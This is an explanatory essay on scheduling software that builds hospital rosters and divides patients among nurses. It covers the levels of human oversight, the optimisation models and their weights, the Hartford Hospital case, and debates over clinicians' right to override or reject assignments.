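# Human oversight of software that assigns hospital shifts and patients, and its effect on clinicians' workload

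## How hospitals assign shifts and patients, and who decides

Hospitals care for patients around the clock, so someone has to decide who works when and which patients each person looks after. A senior nurse or head of department used to do this on paper. Many hospitals now use software for part of the job: to forecast how many staff a shift will need, schedule staff, or divide a ward's patients among the nurses and doctors present. These operational decisions are separate from diagnosis and treatment, but they determine how many patients a nurse has at once, how sick those patients are and how much sleep the nurse has had. People disagree about how much say staff should keep over such software and whether it makes their workload lighter or heavier.

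### Staffing, rosters and patient assignment

Staffing means deciding how many people, with which skills, a unit needs on a shift. In American hospitals, the nurse manager, who runs a unit and is responsible for its budget, traditionally sets a target based on the expected number of patients, then adjusts it on the day of the shift. For *Scheduling Is Everything* (2025), Stimpfel, Leep-Lazar and colleagues interviewed ten staff nurses and six nurse managers at one large urban teaching hospital. One manager described a daily "huddle" in which units compare absences and learn which floors can lend a nurse.

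Hospitals with fewer nurses per patient tend to have worse outcomes, including more deaths. Park and Newbold (2026) point out in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* that this evidence is observational, and well-staffed hospitals may be better in other ways. A unit can meet its staffing target and still be short of nurses. Park and Newbold cite a survey of 122 British acute hospitals in which 82% of wards met the recommended ratio of nurses to beds by day, while the hospitals together lacked about 4,100 of the 35,700 hours of direct nursing that their patients needed. Nurses' skills also matter. In a 2021 survey that Stimpfel and colleagues cite, only about a quarter of critical care nurses thought that the skills on hand matched the patients' needs more than 75% of the time.

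The roster, or schedule, sets out who works which shift. Nurse managers usually make it weeks ahead, on paper or in a home-made spreadsheet. Some units let staff enter the shifts they want, some have a committee of nurses draft the roster, and in some the longest-serving nurses choose their holidays first while newcomers work more nights. The manager typically makes the final decision. Doctors' rosters follow much the same pattern, with a head of department in the manager's place.

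A bad roster wears people out, for example by leaving a nurse less than 11 hours between two shifts or scheduling several long shifts in a row. One nurse told Stimpfel and colleagues that three night shifts in a row brought on a migraine that lasted a full day. Another waited four months for a doctor's appointment that would fit around work.

Patient assignment means deciding which nurse or doctor on a shift looks after which patient. On a hospital ward, this is traditionally done by the charge nurse, who runs the unit during that shift. The charge nurse assigns patients at the start of the shift and revises the assignments whenever a patient arrives, leaves or gets worse. A poor assignment can leave one nurse with the two most demanding patients while a colleague has time to spare, or give a new graduate a patient whose condition is beyond their experience. Assignments can also be deliberately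 unfair. A nurse in the same study suspected that people who called in sick were given the longest-running room and the most difficult people to work with when they returned. This is one nurse's suspicion, but it is a reason not to assume that assignments were fair before software was introduced.

### One unit, from the roster to an admission

An imaginary medical unit with 24 beds and one nurse for every four patients needs six nurses on each shift. With two 12-hour shifts a day, that makes 84 nurse shifts a week. Full-time nurses in American hospitals typically work three such shifts a week, so the unit needs 28 of them, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

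About a month ahead, the nurses enter the shifts they would like and mark the days they cannot work. One of them then evens out the plan by moving people from crowded days to thin ones, and the manager checks the result. Nurses at the hospital that Stimpfel and colleagues studied described this step using the scheduling grid, where each column is a shift and each row is a nurse. A manager who reads down the columns sees whether the unit has enough staff, but only someone who reads along the rows notices that a mother of young children has three consecutive 12-hour days and will not see her children awake until the fourth day. The nurse who described that problem added that some colleagues wanted three consecutive days and did not get them.

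That Tuesday the unit has 22 patients, and one of its six nurses calls in sick. The nurse may be ill, or the roster may have left no other way to get to an appointment, which is how one of the nurses interviewed explained the frequent sick calls at that hospital. The manager asks for a spare nurse at the morning huddle, but none is available, so two of the remaining nurses take five patients each and the other three take four each.

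Suppose a man with pneumonia needs to be moved from the emergency department to a ward. Going by patient numbers alone, he could be assigned to any of three nurses, who have four patients each. But one nurse has a patient who is about to go home, another has two patients who need help every hour, and the third recently qualified. The charge nurse picks the nurse with the discharge and asks a colleague to help with the paperwork. This decision takes a minute and is barely recorded. To make the same choice, software needs more than a headcount. It usually uses a workload score, a number that represents how much work a patient involves.

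### Degrees of human involvement

Software can be used at any step in this process, and it can leave more or less of the decision to the people involved. The easiest way to tell how much it leaves to them is to ask what happens if the charge nurse does nothing.

- The software advises. A screen shows which nurse has the lowest workload score. The charge nurse assigns the patient as before and can ignore the screen.
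- A person must approve. The software proposes a nurse, and the assignment waits until the charge nurse confirms it. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means working out an alternative.
- A person may veto. The software makes the assignment and notifies the charge nurse, who can reverse it. If the charge nurse is busy with a patient and misses the message, the assignment stands.
- A person sees only exceptions. The software assigns every admission and alerts the charge nurse only in unusual cases, for instance when every nurse is above a set limit. The charge nurse never looks at most assignments, and whoever set the limit has decided which ones come up for review.

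One hospital may use several of these at once, with software that only advises on staffing but assigns patients subject to a veto. Park and Newbold make a similar distinction between decision support, which recommends while a person acts, and "agentic" systems, which choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each step. They classify most clinical AI today as decision support. They worry that mistakes made by agentic systems would no longer be independent of one another. A badly chosen setting could repeat, for every patient the system handles, a misjudgement that a tired charge nurse would make on only one ward on one afternoon. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet observed it in nursing on a large scale.

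A person needs time, information, authority and freedom from penalty to exercise the control they have on paper.

Ward staff have little time to review the software's proposals. One nurse interviewed by Stimpfel and colleagues sometimes ran the unit while caring for three patients, working from 6:30 a.m. to 8 p.m. Someone in that position can click "approve" but can hardly check the reasoning behind each proposal. Park and Newbold conclude that hospitals should treat oversight as work and provide staff for it.

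An informed reviewer knows that the software exists, what it took into account and what it left out. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score cannot tell whether the score accounts for a three o'clock discharge.

Whoever oversees assignments needs enough authority to fix the problems they find. A charge nurse who is allowed to refuse an assignment but not to call in another nurse can only move the extra patient from one colleague to another. In the American hospitals that Stimpfel and colleagues describe, the nurse manager, one level above the charge nurse, controls the budget.

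Freedom from penalty is the easiest condition to overlook. If a hospital counts how often each charge nurse overrides the software and brings up the count at appraisals, careful nurses will override it less, even when they are right. If any of the first three conditions is missing, the review is only nominal, because the person approving the decision lacks the time, information or authority to change it.

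### Burnout and control over work

Burnout is a lasting state caused by chronic stress at work, so a single terrible shift does not amount to burnout, though a year of them may lead to it. The first of its three dimensions is exhaustion that days off do not cure. The second is detachment, in which a nurse grows cynical about the job or starts treating patients as tasks. The third is a reduced sense of accomplishment, the feeling that the work no longer does any good. Researchers usually score the dimensions separately because a nurse can be exhausted and still find the work worthwhile.

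Much of the argument about scheduling software rests on the demand-control model, which the researcher Robert Karasek set out in 1979. Demands are the amount of work a job involves and the pace it requires. Control is a person's say over how and when to do the work, together with the chance to use their skills. The model predicts that high demands do the most harm where control is low. A nurse without control cannot reorder tasks, swap a shift or ask for help before the work becomes unmanageable. Software that spreads patients more evenly among nurses could therefore lower the demands on the most heavily loaded nurse, but it could also lower everyone's control if it ended shift swaps or the charge nurse's discretion. The model alone does not predict which effect would be larger. The American study was broadly consistent with the model, in that nurses with more say over their shifts were happier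 with the schedule and accepted that they would not always get what they had asked for. But it covered only 16 people at one hospital, and they talked about satisfaction, not burnout as such.

### How far hospitals have gone

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published case studies of algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's tasks, in four Italian and two French hospitals. *Algorithmic Management in the Healthcare Sector* (Bisaschi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2025) found more digitalisation than automation in the Italian hospitals. Staff there had moved from manual records and in-person visits to shared data and remote consultations, but people still made the decisions. One of the Italian tools handled data on drug spending, the rest were for telemedicine, and none built rosters or assigned patients to nurses. The researchers concede that the tools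 they studied are not algorithmic management in the strict sense.

Two French hospitals used software to predict activity in the emergency room. At one, which has 1,701 beds, the software has estimated each emergency patient's chance of needing a bed since 2014, so that bed managers can start looking for one early. An emergency nurse there who entered the data every day did not know that the algorithm existed. At the other hospital, software introduced in 2019 forecasts the flow of patients over the next 24 hours and the next five days. Bisaschi and colleagues give its accuracy as 90% on average in one passage and as usually above 96% in another.

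That second hospital does use its forecasts for staffing. The general manager explained that the hospital used to replace anyone on leave immediately, but now first checks whether the shift needs a replacement. On a busy day, it can call in extra staff for two hours at a time. The software also helps plan doctors' schedules based on the expected workload and the doctors' own wishes, which saves a head of department about an hour a week. Staff make all of these decisions, with advice from the software. If the forecast is too low and the manager trusts it, the people on the shift have to work without a replacement for an absent colleague.

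The head of the emergency unit at the first French hospital thought it might one day evaluate doctors by comparing their decisions with the software's, but only once it was sure the software worked well. The second hospital's software can already track how many patients a doctor has seen and for how long. The head of emergency services there called that measure useless and promised to oppose its use for as long as he worked at the hospital.

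Bisaschi and colleagues conclude that the French tools reduced stress and shortened waits. I would be wary of that.

The conclusion is based on interviews with staff, managers and suppliers in 2022. The researchers did not measure stress before and after, and they reached one of the two hospitals through the company that sold it the software. A technology specialist at the other hospital found it hard to say whether stress had fallen. None of the six hospitals had consulted a union.

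National surveys in the United States give only a partial answer. *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (Aydin, Agac and colleagues, 2026) used the American Hospital Association's survey for 2022, which included a direct question about staff scheduling. Of the 2,979 hospitals analysed, 19% used AI for it. The study excluded more than half of the database's 6,193 hospitals because of missing data. If none of those excluded used AI for scheduling, the true share would have been about 9%.

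More recent figures are higher but measure something else. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and that 53% used it to "facilitate scheduling". The survey question's examples were predicting missed appointments and predicting how fully surgeons will use their reserved operating time, so a hospital could truthfully report this use and still write its nurses' rosters by hand. Park and Newbold, writing about nurse staffing, cite a rise from 51% to 67% between 2023 and 2024. Those percentages come from the same kind of question and cover only hospitals that already used predictive AI, so they do not show how common staff scheduling software is, and the lower figure for 2025 does not mean that use has fallen.

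Some systems are already in use, such as Timpani, the hospital chain HCA's scheduling tool, but research has lagged behind. In *Scheduling is Everything* (2025), NYU Rory Meyers College of Nursing's summary of the interview study, Stimpfel said that most work on AI in scheduling was about patients' appointments rather than staff. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review from November 2026, found little evidence on workforce planning. Much of that evidence came from models, prototypes and opinion surveys, with few results from software running across a whole hospital.

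## How software builds a roster and divides patients among nurses

Software can forecast how many patients will come, convert that forecast into a number of nurses, build the roster, assign patients at the start of a shift and repair the plan when someone is absent. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a scoping review from September 2026, found that the studies it covered used machine learning mainly to forecast demand and optimisation mainly to build rosters. Optimisation means searching for the best-scoring plan among all those that obey a set of rules, and people write the rules and decide how plans are scored.

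### From patients to nurses

The emergency department at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut forecasts demand for each hour of its next six-week schedule, starting from the number of patients it had at the same hour in a recent six-week period. In *Optimization Automates Emergency Department Nurse Scheduling at Hartford Hospital*, Na, Pauphilet and colleagues use fixed ratios to calculate how many nurses those patients need: one nurse for every one or two patients in the resuscitation area, five in the main treatment areas, seven in the area for behavioural patients and twelve in the area for less urgent cases. A forecast of 23 patients would therefore require five nurses in a main treatment area (23 divided by five is 4.6, rounded up) but two in the less urgent area.

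The division is easy, but the forecast may be wrong. If it is too high, the hospital pays for nurses it doesn't need, and if it is too low, the nurses have more work. Hartford's forecast is also fairly old by the time staff work the shifts based on it. Managers start preparing the schedule two weeks before they announce it, and they announce it three weeks ahead. The figures for any given week come from ten weeks earlier.

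The system allows for this with robust optimisation, which plans for a range of possible demand instead of a single forecast. Na and colleagues set the range using past changes in demand over ten-week gaps. The software looks for staffing levels that perform acceptably in the worst case within that range. A wider range gives more protection against unusually high demand but usually requires more nurses, so choosing its width is partly a decision about who bears the risk.

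### The roster as a set of yes-or-no decisions

The imaginary 24-bed unit has 28 nurses and two 12-hour shifts a day. The software represents the unit's roster as a set of yes-or-no variables, where x(n,d,s) equals 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d and 0 if not. A four-week roster has 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 variables, and the number of ways to fill them in has 473 digits.

Nearly all of those combinations break a rule. Rules that every roster must obey are called hard constraints, and typical ones look like this:

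- Coverage: Σₙ x(n,d,s) ≥ R(d,s). The number of nurses on each shift must reach the minimum, R.
- One shift a day: x(n,d,day) + x(n,d,night) ≤ 1.
- Rest: x(n,d,night) + x(n,d+1,day) ≤ 1. Nobody goes from a night shift straight into a day shift.
- Qualifications: the same sum as for coverage, taken only over nurses who can run the unit, must be at least 1 on every shift.

Soft constraints are wishes that a roster may fail to meet at a price. The software adds up the prices and looks for the lowest total:

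minimise w₁ × (missing nurses) + w₂ × (overtime shifts) + w₃ × (refused requests)

Each w is a weight that sets how much one failure of that kind counts. Missing nurses can appear in this sum even though coverage is a hard constraint, because a hospital can set both a required minimum and a higher target.

*Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets out the scoring rules for a contest between rostering programs. A roster receives 30 penalty points for each nurse it falls short of the preferred staffing level, 20 for each shift above a nurse's contracted maximum and 10 for each shift given to a nurse who had asked not to work it. Under these weights, a roster that leaves one place empty scores better than one that fills it by refusing four requests, though a charge nurse might well prefer the second.

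Some systems rank the goals instead of weighting them. Six wards at the University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan are trying out a program that minimises penalties in the top rank first and uses the next rank only to break ties. Granting more requests at a lower rank therefore cannot make up for a failure at a higher one. The program also squares the size of many failures (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025, *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*). Being two nurses short on one night adds 4 penalty points, while being one nurse short on each of two nights adds 2 in total, so the program tends to spread shortages out.

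### How one weight decides who works the weekend

Suppose the unit has its minimum number of nurses for the day shifts on Saturday and Sunday but is one below the preferred level on both days. Either Ruth or Tom could fill the gap. Ruth has asked for both days off. Tom has made no request, but he has already worked the maximum number of weekends in his contract. Under both contracts, the nurse should work a whole weekend or none of it.

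The competition's weights are 30 points for each missing nurse, 30 for each weekend a nurse works above the maximum, 30 for each weekend when a nurse works only one of the two days, and 10 for each refused request. The table shows the total penalty under those weights and with the weight for a refused request raised to 20.

| Who works | Refused request costs 10 | Refused request costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
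| Ruth, both days | 20 | 40 |
| Tom, both days | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody | 60 | 60 |
| Ruth one day, Tom the other | 100 | 110 |

In the first case Ruth works the weekend, and in the second Tom does. The two options tie at a weight of 15, which is where the assignment switches. The patients, nurses and contracts are the same in both columns. Whoever chose the weight decided whether two refused requests matter more than one extra weekend, perhaps without thinking of Ruth or Tom.

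### Finding the best roster

An integer programming solver first solves a much easier version of the problem in which variables can be fractions, as if a nurse could work 0.6 of a shift. No real roster can beat the score of this solution. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as whether or not a particular nurse works on Saturday, and discards every case that cannot improve on the best roster found so far. If it runs to the end, it proves that no better roster exists under the rules and weights it was given.

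Constraint programming works out how each choice limits the others. If Ruth works on Tuesday night, the program removes Wednesday's day shift from her options. That may leave only two people for Wednesday, which narrows the choices further. When no valid option remains, the program goes back and changes an earlier choice. Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, recommend constraint programming for handling complicated rules, and integer programming for dividing shifts fairly.

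A children's hospital at Sheba Medical Center in Israel adopted a constraint-programming system for its doctors' night calls in 2025. Its previous software filled one shift at a time in a fixed order of priority, and chief residents, the doctors who manage the roster, used spreadsheets to find and correct imbalances. The new system considers the whole month at once and improves a roster by repeatedly changing parts of it. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* (Gilad, Farbstein-Aljanati and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of monthly schedules with more than six night calls for one doctor fell from 16.6% to 3.9%. The average doctor's calls rose from 4.0 to 4.5 a month, because fewer doctors shared about the same number of calls.

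In reinforcement learning, a program tries out assignments in a simulation, receives a reward for each and gradually makes high-reward choices more often. People still decide what earns a reward. In *NurseSchedRL*, Koduri (2025) trained such a program to match nurses with home-care patients. The reward rises by 5 points for each skill that the patient needs and the nurse has, and falls by at most 0.2 for the nurse's fatigue. Koduri reports less fatigue than under simpler methods, but with these numbers fatigue can do little more than decide between equally skilled nurses. The patients were simulated, and a language model generated the nurses.

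Language models can also help with rosters, though they do much better with a solver. In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) replaced the numerical weights in 15 rostering problems with phrases such as "slightly prefers" and "strongly prefers". When a model wrote the rosters directly, 13 of the 15 attempts broke a hard constraint or produced no roster. When the same model wrote code for a solver, nine of the resulting rosters were optimal and the other six were within two penalty points of the optimum. With this approach, a head nurse could describe the ward's priorities in ordinary words, but the model would have to choose the numerical weight for a phrase like "strongly prefers".

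*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on writing rosters without a solver. On one set of nurse rostering problems, the models obeyed every hard constraint in 97% of easy cases, 62% of medium ones and under 2% of hard ones. Across the wider benchmark, which also covered factory schedules and university timetables, listing the same rules in a different order could change the number of violations. The study did not test the strongest models now available.

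### Dividing patients among the nurses on a shift

After the roster sets who works each shift, a person or a program must divide the patients among the nurses. Brandt, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated patient-to-room and nurse-to-patient assignment in hospital wards*, found that researchers most often aim to balance the nurses' workloads. In the standard version of the problem, from the *Proceedings of the 2022 XCSP3 Competition* (2022), a nurse's workload is the sum of their patients' acuity scores. Each nurse works in only one zone of the hospital, with limits on both the number of patients and the total score.

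As mathematics, this resembles the roster. A variable y(i,k) equals 1 if nurse k looks after patient i, and every patient has exactly one nurse. If pᵢ is the patient's workload score, the nurse's load is L(k) = Σᵢ pᵢ × y(i,k). One way to balance the work is to minimise the largest load:

minimise the largest L(k), with Σₖ y(i,k) = 1 for every patient i

Take six patients with scores of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and three nurses. The scores add up to 18, so the largest load cannot be below 6. The software can reach that figure exactly:

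- Nurse A: 5 + 1 = 6
- Nurse B: 4 + 2 = 6
- Nurse C: 3 + 3 = 6

Now suppose that the patient with a score of 2 is confused, keeps trying to get out of bed and really needs 5 points' worth of work. Nurse B is carrying 9, although the screen still shows 6 for everyone. (How often workload scores miss work of this kind is a separate question.)

A charge nurse who knows about the patient can swap Nurse B's patient with a score of 4 for one of Nurse C's patients with a score of 3. The real loads become 6 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. No assignment could bring the heaviest load below 8. The real scores add up to 21, so a maximum of 7 would require exactly 7 for each nurse, and no patient has a real score of 2 to pair with a patient who scores 5.

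The same swap looks worse on the screen, where the recorded scores now give loads of 6, 5 and 7, and the largest load has risen from 6 to 7. Anyone who judged the charge nurse by the software's measure would count a good correction as a mistake.

The choice of measure can change how patients are divided even when the scores are right. With the corrected scores, a program that minimises only the largest load would rate loads of 8, 8 and 5 the same as 8, 7 and 6, because both have a maximum of 8. Some of the programs that Brandt and colleagues review instead minimise the variance, a measure of how far the loads spread around their average, and these would choose 8, 7 and 6.

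Nurses with equal scores may also walk different distances, for example if one has patients at opposite ends of the ward and the other's patients share a room. Brandt and colleagues therefore designed a model that assigns patients to rooms and nurses to patients at the same time. It accounts for walking distances and is meant to keep down the number of nurses who enter each room, partly to limit the spread of infection. They tested it on data from a ward in Amsterdam and on artificial cases.

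A person can divide six patients among nurses on paper, but the imaginary unit has 22 patients and five nurses, which allows about 2.4 quadrillion possible assignments. No known method always finds the best one quickly as wards get larger, so programs often use heuristics, which are shortcuts that find a good answer without proving that it is the best.

### Repairing the plan

When a nurse calls in sick, the software has to repair the roster while limiting how much it changes. If it solved the whole roster again, the new one might have an excellent score and still be useless, because it could move the shifts of a dozen people who have already arranged childcare.

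One way to keep a revised roster close to the existing one is to add a penalty for every changed shift. The system at Yamanashi instead tries each nurse's existing shift first and changes it only to satisfy the rules or improve the score. The head nurse can lock some shifts, clear others and restart the search. In tests with 10 to 50 nurses and a one-minute limit, Nabeshima and colleagues found that this method improved rosters faster than the penalty method, with fewer changes. When the search ran for an hour, changes accumulated because each automatic restart began from the latest roster rather than the original.

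Patient assignments need repairs during the shift too. Suppose the scores in the six-patient example are correct, and a seventh patient arrives with a score of 4. Whichever nurse takes the new patient goes up to 10. But if Nurse B takes the new patient and passes the one with a score of 2 to Nurse A, the loads become 8, 8 and 6. This requires a handover, and one patient has to get used to a new nurse in the middle of the day. A program that balances scores will always make that trade unless somebody has added a penalty for handovers.

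### The Hartford Hospital system

Hartford Hospital has 867 beds and more than 100,000 emergency visits a year. Its emergency department has over 200 nurses, who fill 13 kinds of position and belong to nine tiers based on experience and qualifications. The department used to set the same staffing targets for every day of the week, although demand varied. Preparing each six-week schedule of about 3,600 nurse shifts and managing changes to it took 88 hours of manual work. Academics, consultants and the hospital's nurse managers began developing a replacement for this process in 2020.

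The system works in two phases. In the first, it sets the number of nurses for each position and shift, using the forecast and ratios described above. It minimises a weighted sum of the total number of shifts, the worst-case shortage and the number of changes from the usual staffing levels.

The second phase assigns those shifts to individual nurses. Its weighted sum covers shortages, nurses' dissatisfaction, surplus or unassigned shifts, and training, which counts as a benefit. At the time of the paper, shortages had the highest priority, followed by dissatisfaction. A nurse's dissatisfaction score rises with overtime, work on days off, and unwanted dates or patterns of shifts. It falls with preferred dates, preferred patterns and a greater variety of positions. Variety lowers the score even for a nurse who would rather stay in one area. A further step, much like the patient assignment problem,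 divides the training of colleagues among nurses by minimising the largest number of training shifts that any one nurse has to lead.

Most of the results Na and colleagues report are modelled. They computed the schedules the software would have produced for past periods and compared them with the hospital's usual ones.

| Modelled result | Usual schedule | Software's schedule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
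| Nurse shifts a day, late 2020 | 56 | 51.3 | −8% |
| Nurse shifts a day, May–July 2021 | 48.3 | 45.7 | −5% |
| Overtime shifts a day, May–July 2021 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −85% |
| Dissatisfaction score, May–July 2021 | 101 | 96 | −5% |
| Missing nurse shifts a day, December 2022–January 2023 | 5.08 | 4.66 | −8% |
| Missing nurse shifts a day, July–December 2022, recalculated weekly | 1.85 | 1.39 | −25% |

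These comparisons produced the paper's headline figures of 5–8% lower staffing costs, 8–25% better coverage, 85% less overtime and 5% higher satisfaction. The satisfaction figure is the fall in the dissatisfaction score from 101 to 96, and nobody surveyed the nurses for it. The 25% improvement in coverage depends on recalculating staffing levels every week, and managers would then have to ask several nurses to change shifts already scheduled. Without the weekly recalculation, the improvement for the same months was 14%.

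In the late 2020 test, the software cut the daily shifts to 50.4 when it treated its forecast as exact, but the shortage rose from 0.17 to 0.21 missing shifts a day. The robust version, which plans for a bad case, used about one more shift a day and reduced the shortage to 0.12.

Lowering staffing costs by scheduling 5% fewer shifts for the same number of patients gives each nurse on duty slightly more work on average. The model does not penalize this extra work as long as the required nurse-to-patient ratios are met.

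The hospital's projected saving of $728,088 a year should also be read with caution. About $569,000 of it comes from the 2.6 fewer shifts a day in the 2021 comparison. But when the software first identified spare shifts, the hospital still had to use all the hours in its nurses' contracts, so it turned the shifts into training. The training may have been a good use of the time, but the hospital still paid for those hours. The projection is also based on a period of low demand, and by 2022 the department was busier and had raised its staffing.

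Fewer results come from actual use. Hartford used the software partially in March 2023 and fully from April. The schedule it announced on April 30 had no overtime, met 92% of the preferred dates and contained only one undesirable shift pattern. These figures describe the schedule as announced, before anyone called in sick. Na and colleagues give no comparable figure for preferred dates under the old method, and they postponed a fuller evaluation until they had more data.

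Before the software was introduced, managers acted on advice from the first phase's model, which was to schedule fewer weekend shifts and more shifts from 11 a.m. to 11 p.m. From January 2021, the department moved 80 nurses from working every second weekend to every third, giving them this benefit two to seven months before they would have qualified for it by seniority. It also tripled the share of nurses on the 11 a.m. shift, mostly by hiring for it, because existing nurses had arranged their lives around their fixed hours.

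### Where a person can intervene

People can change what goes into the software, the weights, the constraints or the finished plan.

**Inputs.** Hartford's nurses enter their availability, preferred dates and preferred patterns. Managers approve or deny days off before the calculation starts, so a day off they deny would not count against the schedule as lost. In the six-patient example, the charge nurse could correct the confused patient's score from 2 to 5 instead of swapping patients by hand. The software could then find an assignment with a maximum of 8, and the next shift would start with the correct score. This works only if the charge nurse has permission to change scores.

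**Weights.** In 2021, Hartford's nurse leaders refused a proposal that would have cut shifts by 8%. They worried about disrupting staffing levels that had stood for decades, about the quality of care and about using old data during the pandemic. The developers added a penalty for departing from the usual levels and adjusted the balance between cost and shortages, and the second proposal made smaller cuts. Hartford's managers can now adjust the weights. They can also limit the worst-off nurse's dissatisfaction score, or leave fairness out altogether, which makes the calculation faster. Staff nurses may not have a say in the weights. At a Taiwanese hospital studied in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four nurse managers and two informatics specialists agreed on them.

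**Constraints.** Head nurses know many rostering rules that they have never written down. At Yamanashi, the developers learned some of these only when the head nurse of the obstetrics and gynaecology ward found something unacceptable in a computed roster. They revised the rules every four weeks for about a year and still regard them as incomplete. After staff nurses complained about demanding shift patterns and uneven time off, the developers added rules that place rest days next to requested leave and share weekend rest more equally.

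Sometimes no roster can satisfy every hard constraint. This was true of 60% of the test cases at Yamanashi, which Nabeshima and colleagues consider typical of the hospital. The program can then treat hard constraints as soft ones with very large penalties, and break those with the lowest priority first. If requested days off rank below staffing levels, the program will deny nurses their days off before it leaves the ward short-staffed.

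Managers at Hartford can edit the finished schedule, and the software shows which shifts an edit would leave short of staff. It also checks whether two nurses are allowed to swap shifts. The developers added these tools after finding that managers without training in optimisation could not realistically rearrange a computed schedule by hand. At Sheba, chief residents review and adjust each draft before publication. Gilad and colleagues had no record of those edits, so they could not tell how much the chief residents contributed to the fairer rosters and how much the software did.

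Changing the software's output fixes only one plan. If a manager gives Ruth her weekend off but leaves the weight for a refused request at 10, the software will choose her again when the same situation recurs.

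## Three views on who should have the last word

Views differ on who should be able to change scheduling software's decisions and who should set the rules behind them. Operations researchers, hospital executives and consultants tend to want software to allocate the work while managers deal with unusual cases. Professional bodies and many nurses want a clinician to be able to reject any allocation. Some unions and researchers think a right to reject comes too late, because by then the hospital has chosen the software, its rules and the number of nurses.

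The views can overlap. The American union National Nurses United wants nurses to be able to override software and to have a say in whether hospitals adopt it.

### Let software allocate and managers handle exceptions

The first argument for central software is that it saves time. At Hartford, each schedule used to take 88 hours. HCA says its scheduling tool, Timpani, saves nurse managers "hundreds of hours", according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Senior nurses could spend those hours with their staff and patients.

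A planner working by hand can also miss conflicts between reasonable rules. Renggli and colleagues modelled one week on a hospital training unit with 33 nurses. The unit needed at least eight people every morning and three every evening, or 77 shifts over the week. But each nurse also had to work at least four days, which made 132 shifts, 55 more than the unit needed. As a result, some shifts had as many as 20 people. When the researchers lowered the minimum to two days, they got a more efficient roster. Someone with a spreadsheet could have spent hours moving nurses between crowded shifts without noticing that the rules caused the crowding.

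KPMG's *Transforming healthcare with centralized AI-powered scheduling* (2025), a sales brochure for a service the consulting firm offers with the software company UKG, adds an argument about fairness. In its model, one team makes staffing and scheduling decisions for the whole organisation, using the same rules everywhere. In a hybrid version, heads of department keep some of the work.

When each department makes its own roster, a manager may favour long-serving colleagues without realising it, and newer staff come to resent working the unpopular shifts. Managers also forget to enforce rules. If a hospital requires anyone who misses a weekend shift to work another weekend within six weeks, someone has to remember each case, and the employee is unlikely to bring it up. Software can apply the rule every time, whether or not the manager likes the person. Colleagues who cannot see how the manager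 decided can mistake even an honest oversight for favouritism, so KPMG expects consistent enforcement to improve morale as well.

Under this model, staff would still pick their own shifts and swap them with one another, while the software checked each choice against the rules on weekends, qualifications, seniority and union contracts. They could also ask to divide their time between a cardiac intensive care unit and a calmer ward, which KPMG suggests might help prevent burnout. In a UKG survey that the brochure cites, 86% of frontline healthcare workers said they most wanted flexible scheduling or self-scheduling.

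However, letting staff choose their own shifts doesn't ensure that the unpopular ones are shared equally. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss hospital that tried self-scheduling and found that staff were no more satisfied, because the unpopular shifts often still went to the same people. Supporters of central software can fairly cite this as a reason to have a system that enforces an equal share.

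Managers who already use software to direct work tend to like it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed firms about such tools for the 2025 working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. Managers thought the tools often improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. These opinions come from the people whose work the tools make easier, and they cover many industries besides healthcare.

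KPMG often hears the managers who make rosters now object that "no one knows my people better than me." A manager may know that one nurse's father is dying and that another can't work well with a particular colleague. Staff worry that a central office will treat them as numbers. KPMG replies that managers' knowledge is much less secure than they think, because it is kept on Post-it notes or in one person's head and is lost when that person leaves. A central system at least collects everyone's preferences and takes them into account.

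That answers the objection fairly well for rosters, because a nurse can enter a childcare commitment a month ahead. It works less well for patient assignment, which KPMG's argument does not cover, because nobody can enter in advance that a patient will be confused at three o'clock and keep trying to get out of bed.

Handling exceptions is also difficult. A manager has to recognise that a case is exceptional, but managers in the OECD survey said that they could not easily follow the tools' logic and that it was unclear who was accountable for the results. Applying one rule to everyone does not necessarily make it fair either. Gerlach and colleagues give the example of letting some employees work only on Mondays and Tuesdays, which may be a reasonable concession to a parent or may push every weekend onto colleagues without children.

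Supporters can reply that a hospital can read and correct a written rule, while it may never notice a manager's habits. This is an advantage over a roster made by hand, provided the people who work under the rule can see it and someone has the power to change it. Even consultants accept that hospitals have not reached this point. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* lists scheduling among the uses that lag behind, partly because of problems with trust and connecting computer systems.

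### Let a clinician reject any allocation

Nurses claimed a right to refuse assignments long before hospitals used AI. In *Patient Safety* (2009), the American Nurses Association took the position that a registered nurse may accept, reject or object in writing to any assignment that puts patients or the nurse at serious risk of harm, and that raising such a concern is an obligation as well as a right. The association goes further in its guidance for individual nurses, *Questions to Ask in Making the Decision to Accept a Staffing Assignment*, which says that nurses who lack the expertise for a unit and its patients must refuse to work there.

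A nurse who rejects a fifth patient forces someone to find another solution, while one who objects in writing may still take the patient, but the hospital can no longer claim that it wasn't warned.

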